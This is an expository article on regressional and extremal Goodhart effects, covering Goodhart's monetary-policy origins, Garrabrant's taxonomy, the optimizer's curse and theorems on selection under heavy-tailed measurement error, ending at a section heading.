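# Regressional and Extremal Goodhart Effects: When Picking the Best-Looking Option Works and When It Fails

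## Proxies, selection and four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects are two ways in which choosing by an imperfect measure can give disappointing results. They are named after Goodhart's law, a remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Both arise when someone cannot observe quality directly and so picks the candidate with the best score on something that tracks quality, as an employer does with test results or an AI developer does with several versions of a model. The top scorer is usually the best choice given the scores, but it is seldom the best candidate in the pool. Choosing from more candidates helps under some conditions and does harm under others.

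### Quality, score and error

The selector cares about true quality, V, but can observe only a proxy, or score, U. The error is X = U − V, so a candidate can score highly through high quality, a large favourable error or both.

A proxy is worth using only if it correlates with quality, meaning that candidates with higher scores tend to be better. But a correlation summarises a whole population, and most candidates are ordinary, so it carries little information about the few top-scoring candidates that a selector picks.

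Selection strength is how extreme the chosen score is. One can measure it by the fraction of candidates kept, or by the number n of candidates from which the selector takes the top one (best-of-n). The effect of selection depends on the regression curve, E[V | U = u], which is the average true quality of all candidates whose score is u. Under best-of-n, the selector knows nothing about the winner except its score, so the winner's expected quality is the height of the curve at the winning score, averaged over the possible winning scores. A larger n raises the winning score, which improves expected quality where the curve rises, makes no difference where it is flat, and reduces expected quality where it falls. Similarly, for a selector who keeps everyone above a cutoff, raising the cutoff helps as long as the candidates it removes are worse, on average, than those who remain.

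Suppose quality is 60, 70 or 80, equally often, and the score is quality plus an error of −10, 0 or +10, equally often and regardless of quality. A score of 90 can only come from a quality of 80 and an error of +10. A score of 80 comes half the time from a quality of 80 with no error and half the time from a quality of 70 with an error of +10, so the average quality at that score is 75. Across the full range of scores, average quality rises by 5 points for every 10 points of score.

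Suppose we now add one misfit per thousand candidates. The measure malfunctions on misfits, so each scores 100 despite having a quality of 40. The correlation between score and quality falls only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69. The regression curve still rises to a quality of 80 at a score of 90, but then drops to 40 at a score of 100.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Average winning score, no misfits | Average quality of winner, no misfits | Average winning score, with misfits | Average quality of winner, with misfits |
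|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 76.2 |
| 1,000 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 96.3 | 54.7 |

Without misfits, choosing from more candidates never hurts, though the winner's quality rises only half as much as its score. When misfits are included, choosing from ten candidates still works almost as well, but choosing from a thousand selects a misfit 63% of the time, which makes the average winner much worse than a candidate picked at random. The winning score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so a selector who watched only scores would not notice the problem.

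### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's own case concerned monetary policy rather than picking from a pool. In the late 1960s he was an economist at the Bank of England, which wanted to know whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people held, had a stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimates the Bank published in 1970 suggested it did. The Bank used this work as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it manage the money supply through interest rates alone.

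The new system began in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 conference paper, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship failed within a couple of years. Goodhart blames much of this on the reform itself, which freed banks to compete for deposits. They raised deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. Narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as its indicator, continued to behave as predicted. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relationship that broke down most was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had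 chosen to watch.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law*, an account posted on a central-banking blog in 2018, he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others took it up, mainly in the social sciences, and the wording most often quoted today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

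### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Strathern's version covers many different failures. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, separated four of them in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and developed the scheme with David Manheim in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The 2018 paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The 2017 post uses basketball as its running example, with height as the score and playing ability as the quality.

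The regressional effect comes from error. Selecting for a high score U also selects for a high error X, so the winner's quality is lower than the score suggests. For example, height correlates with basketball ability and directly helps, so a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be good at the game. He would probably not be as good as the best player in the world, who at the time of the post was 6 feet 3 inches tall, judging by the Most Valuable Player award of the American professional league. Height and ability have no common unit, but we can compare ranks. A typical member of the tallest 1 per cent is a weaker player than a typical member of the ablest 1 per cent. The effect is also called "tails come apart", because the people at the top of one scale are usually not those at the top of the other, even when the two scales are strongly correlated.

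Height is still a reasonable guide for a scout who has only a tape measure. When the regressional effect is the only one present, Garrabrant advises picking the option with the highest score but expecting its true value to be lower than that score. A second measure whose error is independent of the first's can then give a fair estimate of how good the chosen option is. Machine learning researchers do this when they hold back part of their data for a final test.

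The extremal effect occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the relationship was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches. A pituitary disorder had made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout who extended the trend from ordinary men would have predicted that he would be the best basketball player ever. The regression curve must turn downwards somewhere between seven feet and Wadlow's height, but so few people are that tall that it is hard to tell where. Wadlow is like the misfit in the table. People like him are too rare to disturb the overall correlation between height and ability, but a search for the tallest man alive would have found him at once. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such cases by whether the selector's model was too simple or the underlying process changes at the extremes.

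The causal effect occurs when someone raises the score without improving quality. For example, a coach who puts the whole team in high heels makes the players taller but no better at basketball. The adversarial effect occurs when other people know which measure the selector uses and manipulate it for their own purposes, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

The causal effect arises only from intervention, whereas the regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone. Selection keeps the candidates above some score without changing them. Someone who intervenes changes the candidates or their surroundings, which can break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills. Building enough of them in one area alters the wind that the model described. Garrabrant's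 example of pure selection is choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs. The choice does not alter how an algorithm performs, so the causal effect cannot arise. The regressional effect still can, because the algorithm with the best test result probably owes some of that result to luck.

Goodhart's monetary episode fits the causal and adversarial categories much better than the regressional and extremal ones, because the Bank changed the rules and the banks and their customers responded. Garrabrant calls the adversarial effect the main mechanism behind the original law, and the 2018 paper says that its categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed.

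### Disputes over the categories

Readers of the 2017 post immediately disagreed about where the regressional effect ends and the extremal effect begins. One wrote that he would have filed "tails come apart" under extremal, since it also concerns the far end of a scale, and asked whether the extremal effect was just a special case of the regressional one. Garrabrant replied that it was not, although nobody can separate the two completely because regression is always present. His test case was a multivariate normal distribution, the standard bell curve extended to several correlated quantities, which forms an ellipse when plotted. The highest-scoring point is usually not the best point, which is what "tails come apart" means, but expected quality keeps rising with score however far out one looks. This population therefore shows the regressional effect without the extremal one. If a circular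 boundary limits the possible points, the highest-scoring point lies where the boundary permits it, and quality there can be low. Gentle selection then still finds good points, but very hard selection leads to worse ones.

Another reader thought that a failed extrapolation should not be called a Goodhart effect. Garrabrant replied that selection causes the failure if selecting for a high score makes the score unusually large, which in turn creates conditions different from those in which the selector learned the relationship.

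A later post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, raises the opposite doubt, that the regressional effect is the one that does not belong. In the simple basketball case, a seven-footer is better on average than a man of 6 feet 3. Height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. The post argues that if the regressional effect is only the observation that people who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimise it perfectly, then it is obvious, and "Goodhart" should mean the failures beyond that. It allows that the options with the highest proxy scores may differ from the best options more than people expect, and that this might deserve a name.

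This objection seems right when judged against Goodhart's own wording. The relationship between money and incomes did break down in 1973, whereas the one between height and ability survives selection quite well. The post also notes that the correlation between two quantities usually shrinks among the top scorers, but this does little to justify the word "collapse". In the invented population without misfits, if a selector keeps only candidates with a score of 90, the score no longer distinguishes between them, yet they all have the highest quality there is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "benign" for cases in which the correlation fades away while the goal still reaches its maximum. It builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless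 for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. These distinctions are more useful to a selector than the question of terminology, because they depend on what happens to quality.

The objection also assumes that expected quality keeps rising with the score, and error alone can make that false. Garrabrant had called the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, kept to his regressional setting, where error is independent of quality and there is no change of regime at the top. If quality and error are both normal, expected quality rises linearly with the score, as the next section shows. But if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very high quality, expected quality rises under mild selection and then falls back, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In the limit,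 candidates who pass an extreme cutoff are no better on average than candidates drawn at random. Thomas and Kwa chose the word "catastrophic" by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model loses an old skill without becoming much worse than chance at it. Raising the cutoff cannot push the average below that of a random draw as long as the error is independent of quality.

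## Picking the top score when the error is normal

Picking the top score works well when true quality and error are both normally distributed and independent, so that knowing a candidate's quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. A higher score then means higher expected quality, so choosing from a larger pool never lowers the expected quality of the pick.

### Expected quality at each score

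Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government programme that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each trial measures it with an error that has the same mean and standard deviation. If an intervention scores 4, its quality and its error must add up to 4. Since both come from the same distribution, each contributes 2 on average, so the intervention's expected quality is half its score.

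The general case takes a little algebra. A candidate with score u and quality v must have an error of u − v. Because quality and error are independent, the probability density of that combination is the product of two bell curves, proportional to

exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X)),

where Var means variance, the square of the standard deviation. As a function of v, this product is another bell curve. Completing the square gives its centre:

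E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction on the right is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. The regression curve is a straight line whose slope is the reliability. If average quality is μ instead of zero, the expected quality is μ plus the reliability times (u − μ). In Neyman's example, the reliability is 0.5, and quality varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.71 at every score.

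A score of 4 implies a quality of 2 even though the trials are unbiased. Interventions with a quality of 4 do score 4 on average, but they are so rare that most interventions scoring 4 are worse ones that had lucky trials.

If the programme repeats the trial of an intervention that scored 4, the second score will average 2, because the luck in the first trial does not carry over. An intervention that scored −4 will average −2. This is regression to the mean, and it happens without any change in the interventions. The programme can also estimate reliability by repeating the trials of many interventions. If the error is fresh each time, the correlation between first and second scores equals the reliability. Error that persists from one trial to the next makes the score look more reliable than it is.

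### What a larger pool adds

Let m_n be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score then averages m_n times the standard deviation of scores, and multiplying by the reliability gives the winner's expected quality. The correlation between score and quality, ρ, is the square root of the reliability, which lets us simplify the result to

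expected quality of the winner = ρ × SD(V) × m_n,

where SD(V) is the standard deviation of quality. In the example ρ is 0.71, so a selector gets 71% of the improvement that a perfect measure would give.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
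| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's expected quality keeps rising as the pool grows, but more and more slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.69, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43. For large n, m_n grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, so doubling the gain from 100 candidates would take about two million. The gap between the winner's score and its quality also widens, from 1.09 with 10 candidates to 2.72 with 10,000. The quality gap between the winner and the best candidate in the pool is smaller, but it widens too.

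Improving the measure can help more than enlarging the pool. With perfect measurement, a selector would need only about 55 candidates to match the expected quality of the winner that the noisy measure picks from 1,000. Suppose a selector can run 200 tests with independent errors. If it tests 200 candidates once each, the winner's expected quality is 1.94. If it tests 100 candidates twice each and averages each candidate's scores, the error variance halves and the winner's expected quality rises to 2.05.

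The formula also shows that selection achieves little when candidates are nearly alike, because the best candidates are closer to average and error accounts for more of the differences in score. If the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while the error stays the same, the expected quality of the top scorer among 100 candidates falls from 1.77 to 0.56.

### Why the tails come apart

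*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) tries to explain why, when two scales are correlated, the top scorer on one is rarely the top scorer on the other. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best. One possible reason is that too much of a helpful trait does harm, as in the extremal effect. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common but doubted that they were present in every case, and gave an explanation that doesn't require them.

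Two correlated normal quantities form an ellipse on a plot. If score is on the horizontal axis and quality is on the vertical axis, the ellipse's rightmost point is lower than its highest point, because an ellipse has no sharp corner. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but the two points coincide only if the correlation is perfect.

Lewis also offers a model in which wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normal and equally important. Here intelligence is the score and wealth is the quality, and their correlation is again 0.71. If ten people are at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 400 are at least 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, and the most conscientious of the 400 about 3 above. If we treat everyone as being exactly at their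 group's threshold for intelligence, the richest of the ten has a total of about 5.5 and the richest of the 400 has about 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though a typical member of the smaller group is richer.

If one factor explains half the variance in an outcome, someone 4 standard deviations above average on the factor should be about 2.8 above average on the outcome, not 2 as Lewis says in the post. The right multiplier is the correlation, 0.71, rather than its square. About one person in 430 is at least 2.8 standard deviations above average, compared with one in 44 for Lewis's figure. The expected outcome is still less extreme than the factor, but the gap is smaller than Lewis's figure implies.

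As selection gets stricter, the share of top scorers who are also in the same top fraction by quality falls towards zero for any correlation ρ below 1. If score and quality are both measured in standard deviations from their means, the same cutoff z applies to each. Most candidates who pass the cutoff for score only just pass it, because the normal curve thins out so fast. A candidate who scores exactly z has an expected quality of ρz, so its quality must exceed that expectation by (1 − ρ)z to reach the cutoff too. That gap grows without limit as z rises, while the spread of quality around its expected value stays the same, so a candidate who passes on score becomes less and less likely to pass on quality.

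The table shows how this works out for a correlation of 0.71.

| Group kept, by score | Average quality | Share also in the same top fraction by quality | Correlation of score and quality within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Top tenth | 1.24 | 47% | 0.38 |
| Top hundredth | 1.88 | 27% | 0.30 |
| Top thousandth | 2.38 | 17% | 0.25 |

For the top millionth, the overlap is about 4%. Even so, a candidate in the top hundredth by score has a 27% chance of being in the top hundredth by quality, compared with 1% for a candidate picked at random.

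### Weaker correlation among the selected

The last column of the table shows a separate effect, range restriction. Overlap depends on who gets into the top group, while the correlation in this column measures how well the score ranks those already in it. Selecting the top tenth reduces the standard deviation of scores from 1.41 to 0.58, but quality still varies around the regression line by 0.71. The remaining differences in score are therefore small compared with the differences in quality that the score does not predict. The slope of the line is still 0.5, so an extra point of score still predicts half a point more quality.

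People who study only experts can easily mistake the effect of range restriction for evidence that a trait has stopped mattering. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, note that among professional basketball players, height has little correlation with performance, and sometimes a negative one. They also cite a long-running American study of people who took a university entrance test at about age 12, as evidence against some popular writers' claim that extra intelligence brings no advantage above an IQ of around 120. The share with doctorates rose from 24% of those who scored in at least the top 1% to 31% for the top 0.5% and 44% for the top 0.01%. The share with patents rose from 5% to 13% and then 15%, while the share with publications rose from 21% to 32% and then fell to 24%. The results still count against a general ceiling, and they were visible only because the study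 included many people with extreme scores.

Selection can also create a negative correlation where none existed, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. In Lewis's model, intelligence and conscientiousness are unrelated in the whole population, but among the richest tenth their correlation is −0.71. Someone who became rich without much intelligence must have been very conscientious, and vice versa. A reader of the post gave American university entrance tests as another example. Maths and verbal scores are positively correlated across all applicants but may be negatively correlated within a single university, because it tends to admit students with similar totals.

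### Early and adult champions

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, chess and music to find out whether outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly the same people. For a youth academy, early performance is the score, and adult performance is the quality it is trying to select for.

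Güllich and colleagues found that 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not reach that level as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not competed internationally as juniors. They describe the two groups as "nearly 90%" different people. That figure is the share of all athletes in either group who belong to only one of them, which makes the overlap look smaller than the separate percentages do. If half of each group also belonged to the other, the same calculation would make them 67% different.

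The statistics of selection alone could produce a result like this. If early and adult performance followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.71, the top 1% by early performance and the top 1% by adult performance would be 84% different by the same measure, and the top 0.1% groups would be 91% different. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach international junior championships, so the findings are consistent with early performance strongly predicting adult performance.

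Another of the review's comparisons is more misleading. The review reports that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But the groups would be 80% different even if all those children became top earners, because one group is five times the size of the other.

The review also reports a reversal at the very top. Chess players ranked in the world's top three peaked an average of 48 rating points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. World-class athletes started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised other sports more. Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction and regression to the mean cannot explain such reversals.

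They are right about the simplest kind of selection. If early and adult performance are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting people on adult performance alone weakens the correlation but cannot make it negative. The critics mean a different kind of selection. *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's reply that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". In the normal model, this requires early performance to help people get into the sample. That seems plausible for Nobel nominees, since a famous early discovery might win someone a nomination without equally good later work. It seems less plausible in chess, where adult ratings decide who is in the top ten. But the chess comparison has only 15 players in the top three and 9 below them, so chance could account for much of the difference.

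The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the criticism with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of a predictor. The result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines "elite". Selection can also create false trade-offs between different routes to success, much as it does between intelligence and conscientiousness in Lewis's model. The reversal may still reflect how champions develop, but the evidence from elite samples does not establish that.

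Güllich and colleagues advise elite training programmes that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion". This is hard to accept for a programme that wants the best odds for each place it offers. In their own figures, across seven samples, athletes who had reached junior international championships had 49 times everyone else's odds of reaching senior ones. Most senior internationals come from outside the early elite only because so many more young athletes are outside it. A programme that wants to reach most future champions must therefore look beyond the early top performers. To justify passing over them, it would need evidence that some other identifiable group has a better chance per person.

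### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered the same statistics when they chose among options by estimated value and then saw how the chosen one turned out. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from picking that option is 0.85. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.

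The curse does not depend on normality. The selector chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. If each estimate is unbiased, the winning estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the chosen option.

Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a programming mistake made the disappointment shrink too quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the selector picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment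 is 0.07 and the selector is right 98% of the time.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the error is in the forecast rather than the decision. The selector may have chosen as well as the information allowed and still expect too much. Gelman had encountered the problem in a 2007 paper on decision trees with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. In these problems, an analyst picks the better of two actions in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs to value the whole plan. Picking the action with the higher estimate favours overestimates, so the average is too high.

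Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the mean before comparing options. In the normal case, this replaces each score with the expected quality on the regression line. The shrunken estimate is right on average at every score, including the highest, so picking the highest one no longer leads to disappointment. In Neyman's example, the forecast for the winner among 1,000 candidates falls from 4.58 to 2.29.

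This works only if the selector knows roughly how much quality varies. Someone who took the reliability to be 0.7 instead of 0.5 would forecast 3.21, which is still too high. When there are many candidates, their scores can help the selector estimate the variation in quality. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the tests are known to have an error variance of 1, quality has a variance of about 1. A hierarchical Bayesian model, one of the two methods that Gelman and his colleagues tried, estimates the spread of quality and the value of each option together. With only a few candidates, or a poorly understood source of error, the amount of shrinkage depends largely on judgement.

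The alternative is to measure the winner again with independent error. Luck on the first test helped the winner get picked, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second test, so the second score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. This method doesn't require knowing how much quality varies. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the second score would average 2.29.

A single new score is noisy, so a selector who trusts the normal model can do better by combining both scores. With all variances equal to 1, the best estimate of quality is the sum of the two scores divided by three. For example, if the winner scored 4.58 on the first test and only 1 on the second, its expected quality is 1.86. But if the selector retests several finalists and picks the one with the best second score, that score will also be partly due to luck, and an unbiased estimate will require a third test.

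### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all scores are equally reliable and all candidates come from the same population, shrinkage changes the forecasts but not the candidates' order, because it multiplies every candidate's distance from the mean by the same fraction. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others, or when candidates come from groups with different average quality.

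Neyman illustrates this with another 2,000 trials. Half have an error with a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the other half are smaller trials whose error has a standard deviation of 3. Quality has the same distribution in both halves. Reliability is still 0.5 for the precise trials but only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, for the noisy ones. A score of 5 in a noisy trial therefore implies the same expected quality as a score of 1 in a precise one.

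The highest raw scores almost all come from noisy trials. The best of the 1,000 noisy scores averages about 10.2, which implies an expected quality of 1.02, while the best of the 1,000 precise scores averages 4.58, which implies 2.29. Someone who picks the highest raw score would therefore do better without the noisy trials. If they shrink the scores first, the top ten places will almost certainly go to interventions from precise trials.

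Even if the interventions in the noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation of quality, the most promising one still usually comes from a precise trial. After shrinkage, the best estimate averages 2.02 in the noisy trials and 2.29 in the precise ones, because the programme cannot tell which interventions in the noisy trials are the best.

Gelman's point that the curse affects the forecast rather than the decision therefore holds only when the options are equally uncertain. Otherwise, choosing the highest raw estimate favours the options the selector knows least about. Shrinkage can correct for this if the selector knows which estimates are noisy.

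## When the error has heavy tails or varies between candidates

If errors are not normally distributed, choosing from a larger pool can give a worse pick, even when the errors average zero and are unrelated to quality. Whether this happens depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and on whether every candidate's score is equally reliable.

### When a higher score is never worse news

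A higher score never lowers expected quality if the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave density. A density f is log-concave if the slope of ln f never increases from left to right, so each extra point of error divides the density by a factor that stays the same or grows. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) lists the normal, uniform, logistic and exponential distributions as having log-concave densities, but not the Pareto and Cauchy distributions.

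To see why this condition is enough, suppose a candidate with score u has either a high quality h or a low quality l. The error is u − h in the first case and the larger u − l in the second, so the odds in favour of high quality are proportional to f(u − h) / f(u − l). Raising the score by one point raises the error by one point in both cases. Under log-concavity, this multiplies the density at the larger error by a factor no greater than the factor at the smaller error, so the odds of high quality cannot fall. This holds for any two qualities, so the distribution of quality across the pool does not matter.

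Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, showed that when it holds, for a wide class of problems, given any rule for turning scores into decisions, some rule that uses cutoffs does at least as well. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one observation "more favorable" than another if it leads to higher beliefs about quality, whatever the observer believed beforehand. He proved that higher observations are always more favorable exactly when the property holds. So if the error's density is not log-concave, a higher score is worse news in some pool, perhaps one with only two levels of quality.

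The failure does not require large errors. In one of Milgrom's examples, an employee's effort lies between 0 and 0.9, luck adds either 0 or 1, and profit is the sum of the two. An employee with a profit of 1.0 must have made no effort, while one with a profit of 0.1 made an effort of 0.1, so the employer can sensibly pay more for the smaller profit. The highest profits, near 1.9, still come from the hardest workers. If the error is log-concave, the expected true value never falls as the measured value rises. The tails of the error determine what happens at the highest measured values.

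The next table shows the effect of the tails when half the candidates have quality 0 and half have quality 1. The Laplace distribution is an exponential distribution extended in both directions, and the Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²). All three error distributions are centred on zero with a scale of 1.

| Score | Chance of quality 1, normal error | Chance of quality 1, Laplace error | Chance of quality 1, Cauchy error |
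|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With a Laplace error, each extra point makes a large error rarer by the same factor, so raising a score beyond 1 adds no evidence that the candidate is good. With a Cauchy error, that factor shrinks towards 1 as the error grows. An error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is only weak evidence that the candidate is good. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) prove that in this two-quality setting, as the cutoff rises, the share of good candidates above it returns to 50% if and only if the error is long-tailed, meaning that an error above a very high level almost certainly exceeds that level by at least another point.

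This guarantee depends only on the shape of the error. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) discusses a 1965 theorem by the statistician Bradley Efron. The theorem says that if two independent quantities both have log-concave densities, the expected value of each rises with their sum. If only the error is log-concave, expected quality still rises with the score, but expected error need not.

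### One large part or two moderate ones

Thomas and Kwa explain the difference between light and heavy tails with a contour plot. Each contour joins equally probable combinations of quality and error. All candidates with a given score lie on a diagonal line, because their quality and error add to the same number. The most likely combination for that score is the point where the diagonal reaches the highest contour.

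If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the contours are circles and the diagonal reaches its highest contour at its midpoint. For a score of 10, the most likely combination is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two moderately unusual values are much more likely than one extremely unusual one. Leaving out a constant, the log density is −25 for this combination and −50 for a quality of 10 with no error.

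Suppose instead that both densities have heavy tails and are proportional to exp(−√|x|). The contours bend inwards, like a four-pointed star, and the diagonal reaches its highest contour at the star's points. An even split has a log density of −4.47, while all quality or all error has −3.16. Either extreme is therefore nearly four times as likely as the even split. Exponential tails lie on the boundary between these cases, with straight contours that make every split into two positive parts equally likely.

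*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives an illustration from a textbook on heavy tails. If a random group of people has an unusually high average height, probably everyone in it is fairly tall, but if it has an unusually high average number of Twitter followers, probably one member has a huge following and the rest have ordinary numbers.

Selection can still be useful when the error has heavy tails. If quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, normal or otherwise, each accounts for half the score on average. But under heavy tails, few top scorers are close to that average. About half have very high quality, and the rest are ordinary candidates with huge errors.

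The gamble is a bad one when error has the heavier tail. In the square-root example, suppose quality has the same shape but half the spread. At a score of 400, candidates who owe their score almost entirely to error then outnumber those who owe it almost entirely to quality by roughly 2,000 to 1. As the score increases, expected quality first rises and then falls back towards the average.

### When the gain disappears in the limit

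Thomas and Kwa's theorem says that, under certain conditions, sufficiently hard selection is no better than none. In symbols,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The theorem assumes that quality V and error X are independent and that average quality is finite. It also requires the error to be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have an enormous sum, almost always only one of them is enormous. Finally, the error's upper tail must be heavier than quality's by enough that the ratio P(X > t) / P(V > t) grows faster than t raised to some power greater than 1.

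These conditions cover two groups of candidates. Candidates of ordinary quality can pass a very high cutoff t only through a huge error. A few extra points of quality barely change their chance of passing, because an error that reaches t − 2 usually reaches t as well. Selection therefore barely changes the average quality within this group. Candidates of extraordinary quality need little error to pass. Each contributes a quality of about t, so enough of them could raise the average, but the last condition makes them so rare that their total contribution vanishes.

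For example, suppose the chance of an error above t falls as t⁻³. If the chance of a quality above t falls as t⁻⁵, the theorem applies. If it falls as t⁻³·⁵, the share of extraordinary candidates among those who pass shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. But their quality grows in proportion to t, so average quality still rises as √t. A selector who picks one candidate will probably get an ordinary one, even though expected quality keeps rising.

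One reader objected that a return to the population average was hardly "catastrophic", and that an AI company might take the result as proof that selecting on a flawed measure is harmless. The reply was that an average outcome can be bad. If a company uses human feedback to make a language model better aligned, and the model ends up no better aligned than before, the method has failed.

Thomas and Kwa also proved a converse. If the error's upper tail is lighter than an exponential and quality has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, whatever the tail of quality looks like. For example, if the error can never exceed 5, a candidate who scores 100 must have a quality of at least 95.

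El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several specific cases, including the boundary between these two theorems. They first assumed uniform quality between 0 and 1 and exponentially distributed error. Average quality then rises with the score until the score reaches 1, where it levels off. The most that selection can achieve is an average quality of 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.5 for a random draw.

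When they replaced the exponential error with a power law, under which the chance of a large error falls as a fixed power of its size, average quality rose, then dropped sharply and returned to 0.5. From this they concluded that selectors who know only the correlation ρ between score and quality may do harm by keeping a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). That limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

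These figures are too pessimistic as a general rule because they depend on a power-law error and a ceiling on quality. With a ceiling, any score well above it must come from error, so harm sets in early. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, quality also follows a power law, though with a lighter tail than the error. The standard deviation of the error is 1/256 that of quality, but harm sets in only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million, rather than one in 256. If the error is normally distributed, harm never sets in.

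Their theorem for two power laws also contains a mistake. According to the theorem, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top candidates whenever quality has the lighter tail. But the constant in their formula has the required sign only if the exponents of the two power laws differ by more than 1. If the gap is smaller, the correlation stays positive and expected quality keeps rising, which agrees with the condition in Thomas and Kwa's theorem.

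El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found numerically that, with a log-normal error and quality between 0 and 1, average quality seemed to rise, fall and then rise again. They could not prove this, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because a log-normal error meets the conditions of Thomas and Kwa's theorem, so average quality must eventually return to 0.5.

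### Scores of unequal reliability

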